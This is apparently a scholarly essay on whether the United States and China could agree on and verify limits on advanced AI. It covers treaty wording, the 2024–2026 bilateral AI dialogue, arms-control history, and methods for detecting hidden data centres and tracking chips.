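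The draft does fairly well on reciprocity between the United States and China because it sets the same limits for both. The sacrifices would be unequal, though, since Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. The draft's result on the regime test is mixed. As a last resort, it would let a party sabotage or bomb AI hardware in another country, including one that had never signed, but not in order to change that country's government or take its territory. It would also require each party to protect citizens who reported violations to the other side, which no one-party state has found easy and democracies have not always done well.

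### Shared belief in place of shared morality

Whether states need such a limit depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. A government that puts the chance of uncontrolled development killing everyone at 10 per cent and one that puts it at one in ten thousand could agree completely about elections and human rights and still disagree about the limit. Two governments that consider each other illegitimate but both believe the 10 per cent figure would each have a strong reason to keep to the limit, even if they could cheat without detection, because a system that escaped a government's control would kill its own people too.

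Belief about risk thus gives each government its own reason to comply, a role that solidarists assign to shared morality. Scher and colleagues' draft preamble accordingly begins with states "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it does not mention democracy.

Fear of losing a race could also support a ceiling. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would put it at the rival's mercy would want both sides to stop. But the side in front has little reason to agree unless it doubts its lead, and each side would gain by cheating undetected, so a ceiling based on this fear depends almost entirely on catching violations. A ceiling based on fear of losing control of AI is more stable. It still requires each government to believe that the other is afraid, because a government that thinks its rival dismisses the danger will expect it to cheat.

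Values still matter, because governments that agree on the size of the risk could differ over how much economic growth or military power would justify taking it. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable. Most governments would probably say the same in public, but might act differently if they saw a chance of decisive advantage. They would still need to agree on much less than a shared political morality, since almost any theory of good government implies that the people should survive.

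Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents at leading AI conferences (38 per cent) gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpassed humans at all tasks.

The disagreement continued in 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with its main point. Three days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. By the end of the month, President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The two governments agreed that month to talk about the technology, but they can do so without agreeing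 on how dangerous it is. A country will find it hard to persuade a rival that it believes the danger is real if its president and industry leaders dispute that danger in public.

### How environmental protection became a duty of states

Environmental protection became a common rule by another route. Falkner, in *Environmentalism and Global International Society*, traces how states came to accept a duty to protect the global environment, which he calls environmental stewardship. Campaigners took up the idea in industrial countries in the nineteenth century, but early attempts to put it on the international agenda largely failed. States first accepted the duty collectively at a UN conference in Stockholm in 1972, though rich and poor countries were deeply divided, and recognition was universal by the Rio summit of 1992. Falkner and Buzan (2019), in *The emergence of environmental stewardship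 as a primary institution*, expect the duty to last.

Falkner finds that at the core of the duty are an awareness that human activity threatens the planet and an ethic of care for nature. Keeping order among themselves was not why states adopted it. The duty is therefore closer to a shared moral standard than to a rule of coexistence, and states of every regime type have accepted it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that care for humanity's future could support limits on AI.

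The record of compliance is less encouraging. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021), Falkner described the change as shallow, because governments feel obliged to take part in environmental negotiations but less obliged to carry out what they agree. Those that fail to do so draw criticism but keep their standing as members of international society. An emissions treaty is still useful when compliance is partial, since half the promised cuts are better than none. Partial compliance would defeat a ceiling on superintelligence if its supporters are right, because Scher and colleagues argue that nobody anywhere can be allowed to break through it even once.

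Falkner also considers a realist explanation of environmental rules, in which protecting the environment would become imperative for all states only if a catastrophe threatened the state system's survival, as an approaching asteroid would. States would then set their rivalry aside. A ceiling on AI would need to rest on a similar belief that AI poses such a threat. The comparison with an asteroid is imperfect, because people can expect to profit from AI or to use it against a competitor. Danger may also divide states instead of uniting them. In the same interview, Falkner thought severe climate change could lead governments to respond jointly or to fight over scarce resources.

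### Whether any aim can pass as coexistence

If the need test depends on what governments believe, it cannot be enough by itself, because governments could call almost anything they want a condition of survival. The monarchs of the Holy Alliance thought that a successful revolution anywhere endangered every throne, so by their own beliefs, suppressing liberal Naples in 1821 would pass the need test. The suppression fails the regime test, because the Neapolitans could comply only by giving up their constitution.

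The reciprocity test catches a subtler abuse, in which a government proposes a ceiling just above its own best system and just below the one its rival is about to build, and describes this as protecting humanity. In *The transformation of global international society and the security agenda*, Buzan (2020) calls a danger a shared fate if no state can escape it alone, such as pandemics, climate change and rocks from space. Nuclear proliferation and migration are less clear, because they affect everyone but a state can also use them against its rivals. He notes that some Europeans accused Russia of using refugees this way in 2015.

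AI could belong to either group. A system that nobody controls would be a shared fate, while a system that obeys one government is a weapon for that government to use. A government that fears an uncontrolled system could therefore see a limit as a rule of coexistence, while one that expects to own an obedient system could see the same limit as a trap. It is a weakness of the classification that the answer depends on which government is judging, but this also affects rules that nobody thinks are empty. A limit on other countries' emissions is a condition of survival for Tuvalu, whose highest ground is a few metres above the sea, but one policy among many for a large inland country.

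In keeping with Bull's method, one way to test a government's claim that survival is at stake is to look at what it does before its rival has signed anything. A government that really thought uncontrolled development might kill its own people would have reason to restrain its own developers first, at least a little, even if it could not stop the race alone. Neither the United States nor China has yet capped the computation its companies may use.

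## Whether rivals can word a limit on AI without shared political values

When a democracy and a one-party state try to write down a limit on AI that both need, the text can fail because it states a reason one of them rejects, or because it uses words the two governments interpret differently. Since 2024, American and Chinese officials have mostly avoided stating reasons, but they have left many words undefined.

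### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of bargain in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). An incompletely theorised agreement is one in which the parties agree on what to do but disagree about why. Judges with opposite theories of justice, for example, can often decide a case by agreeing on the result and a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper questions. Similarly, one person may want to save an endangered plant because nature has value of its own, another because the plant may contain a useful drug, and both can support the same law.

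Sunstein also saw that people can agree on an abstract phrase and then disagree about the cases it covers. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that thinkers of opposed ideologies, whom UNESCO consulted in 1947, accepted a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why". P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat on the drafting commission, helped keep the text from naming God or nature as the source of those rights. In 1948 no government voted against the declaration, though the Soviet Union and seven others abstained. Leaving out the reasons made the text possible, but governments have argued ever since about what its articles forbid. Rivals who want a limit on AI need to agree on which cases it covers, even if they leave out the ideals behind it.

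Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Some AI researchers worry about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, and others worry about much more powerful systems to come. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps work together on policies both wanted while keeping their separate views. They suggested, for example, protecting public debate from manipulation by AI. Researchers in open societies can probably share that aim. Washington and Beijing could also sign a sentence about it, but they might mean different things by manipulation. An American official might be thinking of foreign bots, while a Chinese official might also count foreign newspapers.

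Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues came closer to the problem of rival states in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which focuses on cooperation between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They argued that cooperation does not require agreement on principles for every area of AI, and that people with different values can sometimes agree on practical matters. They also thought people usually underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement, so they recommended translating important documents and exchanging researchers.

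This argument is persuasive about cultural differences, but differences between political systems are a separate problem. Japan and South Korea are East Asian democracies, so their cooperation with Europe is weak evidence of what a one-party state will sign. Better translation can also show two governments that they disagree more than they had realised.

### A sentence about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Their officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May.

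The Lima sentence is a good example of what Sunstein described, because each side can support it without accepting the other's reason. An American president can support it because he thinks only a person who answers to voters should decide whether to launch missiles. The Chinese Communist Party can support it because it insists on commanding the army, and a machine that launched missiles by itself would be outside its command.

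The sentence covers very little, though. It leaves out the software that detects an attack and advises whoever decides, and a false alarm could mislead that person. It is also a political statement rather than a treaty, and neither government was known to be planning to let a computer launch its missiles. Lima is therefore evidence that rivals can agree on wording for a limit that requires them to give up almost nothing.

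### Two names for one dialogue

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hoped to learn similar things about the United States. Two governments can meet for such reasons without sharing any wider purpose.

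The first session took place in September as part of trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, names the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, as the session's chairs. China's commerce ministry listed "peaceful coexistence" among the principles behind the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The phrase comes from the Five Principles of 1954, and an American official could attend a meeting held under it without endorsing anything else in Chinese foreign policy.

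After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, each government published its own account. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

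The two names are mostly harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers use the term more narrowly, so a lawyer could argue that a break-in by ordinary AI agents is not an "SI incident" and that nobody has to report it. No official is known to have argued this, and a one-line definition would prevent it.

The word "incident" is a more serious problem. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, differed on what would count as one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two sides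 to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

These answers would require states to report different incidents. In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to notify Beijing at once, but under Chan's threshold Washington could have said nothing if the breach did no serious damage.

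Chinese officials seem to see the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations. It proposes that the November talks first settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of AI model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that does not report. This agenda is sensible, and a government could accept all of it without changing its political values.

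### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of a group of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the rule in two ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

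These sentences describe different rules. Suppose an officer launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets. The officer has kept the rule about major operations, because a human launched this one. But the drones decided whom to attack without human involvement, which breaks the rule about military decisions.

The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military use. Read strictly, it also records no agreement on AI, because it presents this statement as Xi's own view, whereas it says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

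So the public has Xi's general sentence in an official Chinese text, but only Bessent's word for the military rule. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the rule. Bessent went to Shenzhen with Trump and had led the earlier talks, so he was well placed to know. But a treasury secretary does not command troops, and a remark in a television interview is weaker than an order to them.

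The rule lacks details that an officer would need. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the rule would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major" either.

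Both accounts could be accurate. The leaders may have discussed military decisions in private, and Beijing may have chosen to publish only the general point. But its silence is informative, because it did publish the commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. Beijing also addresses military AI in writing. A week after Shenzhen, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. That statement endorsed a process, whereas Bessent's rule would restrict what an army may do.

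One possible reason for the silence is that Beijing does not want to be bound by a rule that might slow its forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. American commanders want speed too. Unlike the Lima sentence, a rule about all major operations could slow both armies down.

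### What has followed

The dialogue's next session was due in November. In a speech before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, but named no official source. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or the conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced the meeting.

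It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Bessent did not say in his speech whether it was operating. Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notices.

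Relations have become more hostile in other respects. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from the two leaders' "important consensus", World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reports. Its complaints included new American limits on chips and rented computing power. Three days later the foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Export controls are a separate dispute from human control of AI. But without a joint text, either government can accuse the other of breaking a consensus, and outsiders have nothing to check the accusation against.

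In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. He observes that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. China already makes developers test many AI services before offering them to the public. The main obstacle to an agreement on pre-release requirements is the American president's view of regulation, and a democratic government with a different view could sign one.

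### A treaty that begins with values

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, took the opposite approach. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with all three values in its title. One article requires them to stop AI systems from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. China deliberately has neither, so it could not comply without changing how it is governed.

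The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, other states can join only if they are invited, and every existing party must agree to the invitation.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, unlike the American and Chinese statements. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, and it then binds those that have ratified. Signing alone binds a state to much less. The United States signed under Biden, but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes ratification unlikely while he is in office. The treaty has no court of its own, and the parties report to one another at a conference and settle disputes by negotiation.

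The convention requires less of states on the dangers that most concern rival powers. It leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even states that shared political values could not agree to put their armies under the treaty. The Lima sentence is thin, but it covers a military decision that the convention does not.

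Agreeing on wording about democracy doesn't guarantee that states will practise it in the same way, either. Georgia signed the convention on the first day, and seven weeks later it held an election whose result the European Parliament refused to recognise. Solidarists can fairly answer that the convention gives critics of a government like Georgia's a standard to cite, and that it was never meant to restrain China.

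### Safety, harm and human control

Rivals would find it hard to agree on what "safety" means in a limit on AI, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for developers to check, and the first group is content that violates those values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Developers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of them must be acceptable.

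A Chinese laboratory could report that its model had passed a safety test that was partly about politics. An American laboratory's report might cover whether its model helps people make weapons. If the two governments promised only to "ensure the safety of AI systems", each could keep the promise without learning much about the other's models.

China's use of the word also covers dangers that worry American researchers. Its official AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, includes the danger that humans lose control of AI. Because the word covers both political content and loss of control, negotiators need to name the dangers they mean. Democracies also use the word inconsistently. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its focus. That July, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language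 models that met a test of ideological neutrality. His order covers government purchases and is much narrower than China's rules for the public, but it also makes approval depend on political content.

These governments have already disagreed over what counts as "harm". In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct for information security at the United Nations. It called on governments to curb information that undermines other countries' "political, economic and social stability". The United States saw the proposal as an excuse for censorship, so it preferred to talk about protecting computers and networks.

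The same dispute could recur over AI. Suppose an American chatbot gives users in China an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A Chinese official could call this a cross-border harm to public order, and an American official could call it free speech. If a treaty banned "serious harm", each could accuse the other of bad faith, even though they had never agreed on what the term meant.

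"Human control" is harder, because the ambiguity suits both armies. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets a commander decide in advance to rely on a machine. In 2018 China told a UN meeting that it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that almost nothing qualified. Among other things, the weapon had to act without human control during its entire task and be impossible to stop once started, so a drone with an off switch would be outside the definition even if nobody ever used the switch.

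Xi's phrase from Shenzhen also leaves open which humans are in control. A surveillance system that finds dissidents for the police is under human control in the plain sense, though a liberal may object that the people it watches have no control over it. The plain sense is enough for a limit between rivals, because the danger they share is a system that neither government can stop. An American negotiator who tried to write accountability to citizens into the phrase would be asking for shared political values again.

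Vague words can still be useful by keeping talks going while officials work out the details. The two presidents might have agreed on nothing in Lima if they had insisted on defining "control". But vague words become dangerous when a government stops preparing for an accident because it thinks they already protect it.

### One clause in three drafts

Suppose that, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the two governments wanted a clause about AI agents that can hack into computers. They could base its wording on their reasons for wanting it, the result they want to prevent, or the act they want to prohibit. The wording below is invented for comparison.

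| Basis of the draft | Wording | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | To protect democracy and human rights, each party shall keep AI agents capable of hacking under strict control. | The United States, but not China |
| Results | Each party shall ensure that AI agents on its territory do not harm the safety of the other party. | Both, with different meanings |
| Prohibited acts | No one on a party's territory may test an AI agent's ability to hack while the agent can reach any outside network. | Both, with much the same meaning |

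Beijing would refuse the draft based on reasons because its opening words condemn China's form of government. A Chinese version that began with social stability and the party's leadership would fail in Washington. Negotiators could move the reasons into a preamble, but the reasons could still change what the clause requires in a later dispute. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpret a treaty in the light of its purpose, and they look for that purpose partly in the preamble.

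Both governments could quickly sign the draft based on results, because each could decide for itself what "harm" and "safety" mean. Beijing might consider a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen a breach. Negotiators could remove most of this political ambiguity by limiting harm to deaths, injuries and the loss of power, water or hospital services, which is close to Chan's threshold for reporting an incident. But the clause would then apply only after people had suffered, and the victim would have to prove where the agent came from.

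The draft based on a prohibited act is the one both regimes could sign in good faith. It passes the regime test and does not require either regime to explain why hacking agents are dangerous. It also settles the July case. The rule depends on whether an agent *can* reach an outside network, so OpenAI would have broken it even though OpenAI meant its test to be sealed.

The draft applies only to tests, so it doesn't cover the agents that intelligence services may use against each other. A wider ban would be safer, but neither government would be likely to sign it intending to comply. A list of prohibited acts also goes out of date, because an agent may break into a computer during training that has nothing to do with hacking. The parties could cover some of these cases by adding Triolo's trigger as a second act-based duty, to report any case in which an agent enters a computer in the other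 country without permission.

Careful drafting cannot give a government a reason to comply. A government that thinks the danger is trivial will look for exceptions in even a precise clause.

Before signing, negotiators could check whether they agree on what the draft means by having each side's lawyers apply it separately to the same cases. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, wondered whether "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash. The lawyers could start with his examples and the chatbot that discusses Tiananmen. If their answers differed, the negotiators would know which words to change while changes were still easy to make.

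## Whether compliance can be checked without interfering in domestic affairs

If Washington and Beijing signed a ban on testing hacking agents that can reach an outside network, officials in each country would want to know what happens inside the other's laboratories. The laboratories, chips and data centres covered by any limit on AI are all inside some state, and companies own most of them. Pluralists want states to stay out of one another's domestic affairs, but a government is unlikely to hold back its own developers for long if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same.

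### What inspectors learn besides the answer

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse to open their bases and factories to a rival because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In its view, the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a government could end that fear by allowing the inspections.

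Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum. It must not reveal so much military information that the watching state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If spies and satellites provide the minimum, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

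The minimum depends on how quickly a cheat could succeed and how much it would gain. Suppose that in a given period a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of producing the weapon, and that monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the attempt. The cheat has a 55 per cent chance of losing the rewards of the deal, because finishing the weapon would also reveal the programme. If the weapon would be decisive, that risk may not deter the cheat. But if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, because the inspected state could keep admitting inspectors at no risk to itself.

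Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 shows how checking compliance can interfere in domestic affairs. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The service that had hidden the programmes also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. These inspections came close to what Vincent called intervention. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

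Democracies have also refused inspections. In 1922 and 1930 the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship under construction was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted. Its navy minister feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France how little a British promise of defence was worth.

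Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming this trade-off caused. Saddam also planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so fear for his own safety was probably not his only reason for keeping inspectors away.

### Telling a weapon from a business

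Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since studied weapons technologies that also have civilian uses. They compared 24 technologies, from firearms to drones, by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and by integration, their term for how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will see much that is unrelated to the treaty.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside to check. But countries keep nuclear work apart from most other activities, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the army. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation is why so many states have accepted nuclear inspections. Ships, by contrast, are used widely by both navies and merchants, but outsiders can tell a battleship from a freighter by sight.

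The prospects for arms control are worst for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and neither side wanted the other's inspectors looking closely at its spacecraft.

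Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in this group, and suggest regulating how states use it rather than what they possess. Their expectation is plausible for military software, because without reading the code, it may be hard to tell an algorithm that picks targets from one that sorts parcels.

The forecast is less convincing for a ceiling on training. The 24 technologies studied are weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation. A ceiling would also cover both civilian and military systems, so an inspector who found an oversized training run would not have to determine its purpose. Coe and Vaynman similarly note that if the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, nobody would have needed to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones. Such a ban would have cost the civilian economy a great deal, as would a ceiling on AI.

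### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business while it developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect, and they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

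The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them under inspection. Satellites could not have replaced the inspectors, because the missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night.

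Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States and the Soviet Union made inspection safe enough to accept. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet officials in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership came to think that its generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

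Two cases cannot prove that inspections explain the treaties' different outcomes. Missiles are also easier to check than biological weapons, because they are several metres long and can be counted. A culture of anthrax fits in a test tube, and the tank that grows it may also make vaccines. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts denied that the work was for weapons. Inspectors in the 1970s might have met the same denials.

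The governments differed too. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union in 1972, while Gorbachev, a later leader, badly wanted to cut military spending. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in her latest book that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. A government that intends to cheat is also less likely to agree to inspections. There are exceptions in both directions. The battleship treaties restrained their members for over a decade without inspectors, while years of inspections in Iraq did little to reassure other governments.

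Even as a single case, the INF Treaty shows that a democracy and a one-party state can each let the other's officials into a missile factory while still regarding the other as its main enemy.

### Finding the chips

An agreement that limits AI through hardware has to keep declared data centres within the rules, bring newly made chips under supervision, and find any data centre that a government has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors will fail first at finding hidden data centres. They assess only technical feasibility and do not address objections about sovereignty.

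Satellites can spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one study, an automatic image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a hidden data centre of even 100,000 chips if a government tries to conceal it.

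Hidden chip clusters are a serious problem for the November 2025 draft treaty. Sixteen H100 chips would need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit on training, but satellites would probably miss a hidden cluster of 1,000, which could pass that limit in about twelve days.

Electricity records can help check compliance, but only if power companies share them. Some other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, draw a steady load day and night as AI data centers do, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as usable now for rough detection, but notes that nobody has published an estimate of how often it would raise a false alarm.

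New chips are easier to track than old ones are to find. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. Three firms supply the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record each chip as it left and then check where it went. They would learn a good deal about customers and expansion plans, but little about how any country governs itself.

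Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre, and it is too high to reassure a nervous government.

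### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to find out what it is computing. Ordinary billing and power data can help. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software using such data identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time. The operators in those tests were not trying to fool the software, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

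A treaty between rivals needs verification methods that survive deliberate cheating, and Ansari finds that these are the least developed. A meter inside each chip could count its calculations, but no working prototype exists. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop such a feature, and four more years to spread it widely. If they had started at the start of 2026, the meters would come into wide use between 2031 and 2034. Chinese buyers would also have to trust a meter inside an American-designed chip.

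*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six largely separate ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, outside sensors that measure things like power use, whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence services. Baker, Kulp and colleagues prefer not to rely on any one method. They argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself, although cheats could probably get round the technical ones until engineers have done much more work.

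The cable taps and sensors are the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the missile factory gate. A data centre's operator would declare what the centre had run, and a device that both governments had examined would check the declaration without revealing the model or its code. A working device would considerably ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, but a leak could let a rival steal extremely valuable software.

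Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up a whistle-blower programme in under a year. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but it came some fifteen years after Biopreparat began. Baker and colleagues point out that whistle-blower programmes depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

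The table compares the main methods, with readiness as these researchers judged it in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | What the watched state must allow | What else it might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nothing | Targets for an attack | In use, but poor at finding small sites |
| Electricity records | Access to power companies' data | Other industrial activity | Usable for rough detection |
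| Tracking new chips | Checks at factories and on sales | Customers and business plans | Feasible while few firms make the chips |
| Sensors and cable taps | Foreign-approved devices in data centres | Models and code, if a device leaks | Needs further development |
| Meters inside chips | Replacement of many existing chips | Models and code, if someone tampers with the chip | No working prototype |
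| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Staff who can speak safely to outsiders | Anything the staff know | Quick to set up, uncertain in effect |

A neutral international inspectorate could in principle report whether a state had complied and disclose nothing else. Coe and Vaynman think this would work only if both governments trusted the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep spies out, and Iraq's experience gives governments reason to doubt that it would. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the United States and China to run their own checks alongside the treaty inspectors' checks.

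### Who is easier to watch, and who can command companies

Open societies should be easier to monitor from outside, and Epoch AI's search for AI chips partly supports this. Epoch AI confirmed many of its findings with building permits and company documents, which are easier to obtain where the law makes them public. It could attribute about 1.1 million chips to China but not to particular Chinese owners. However, another 3.4 million untraced chips belong to owners outside China.

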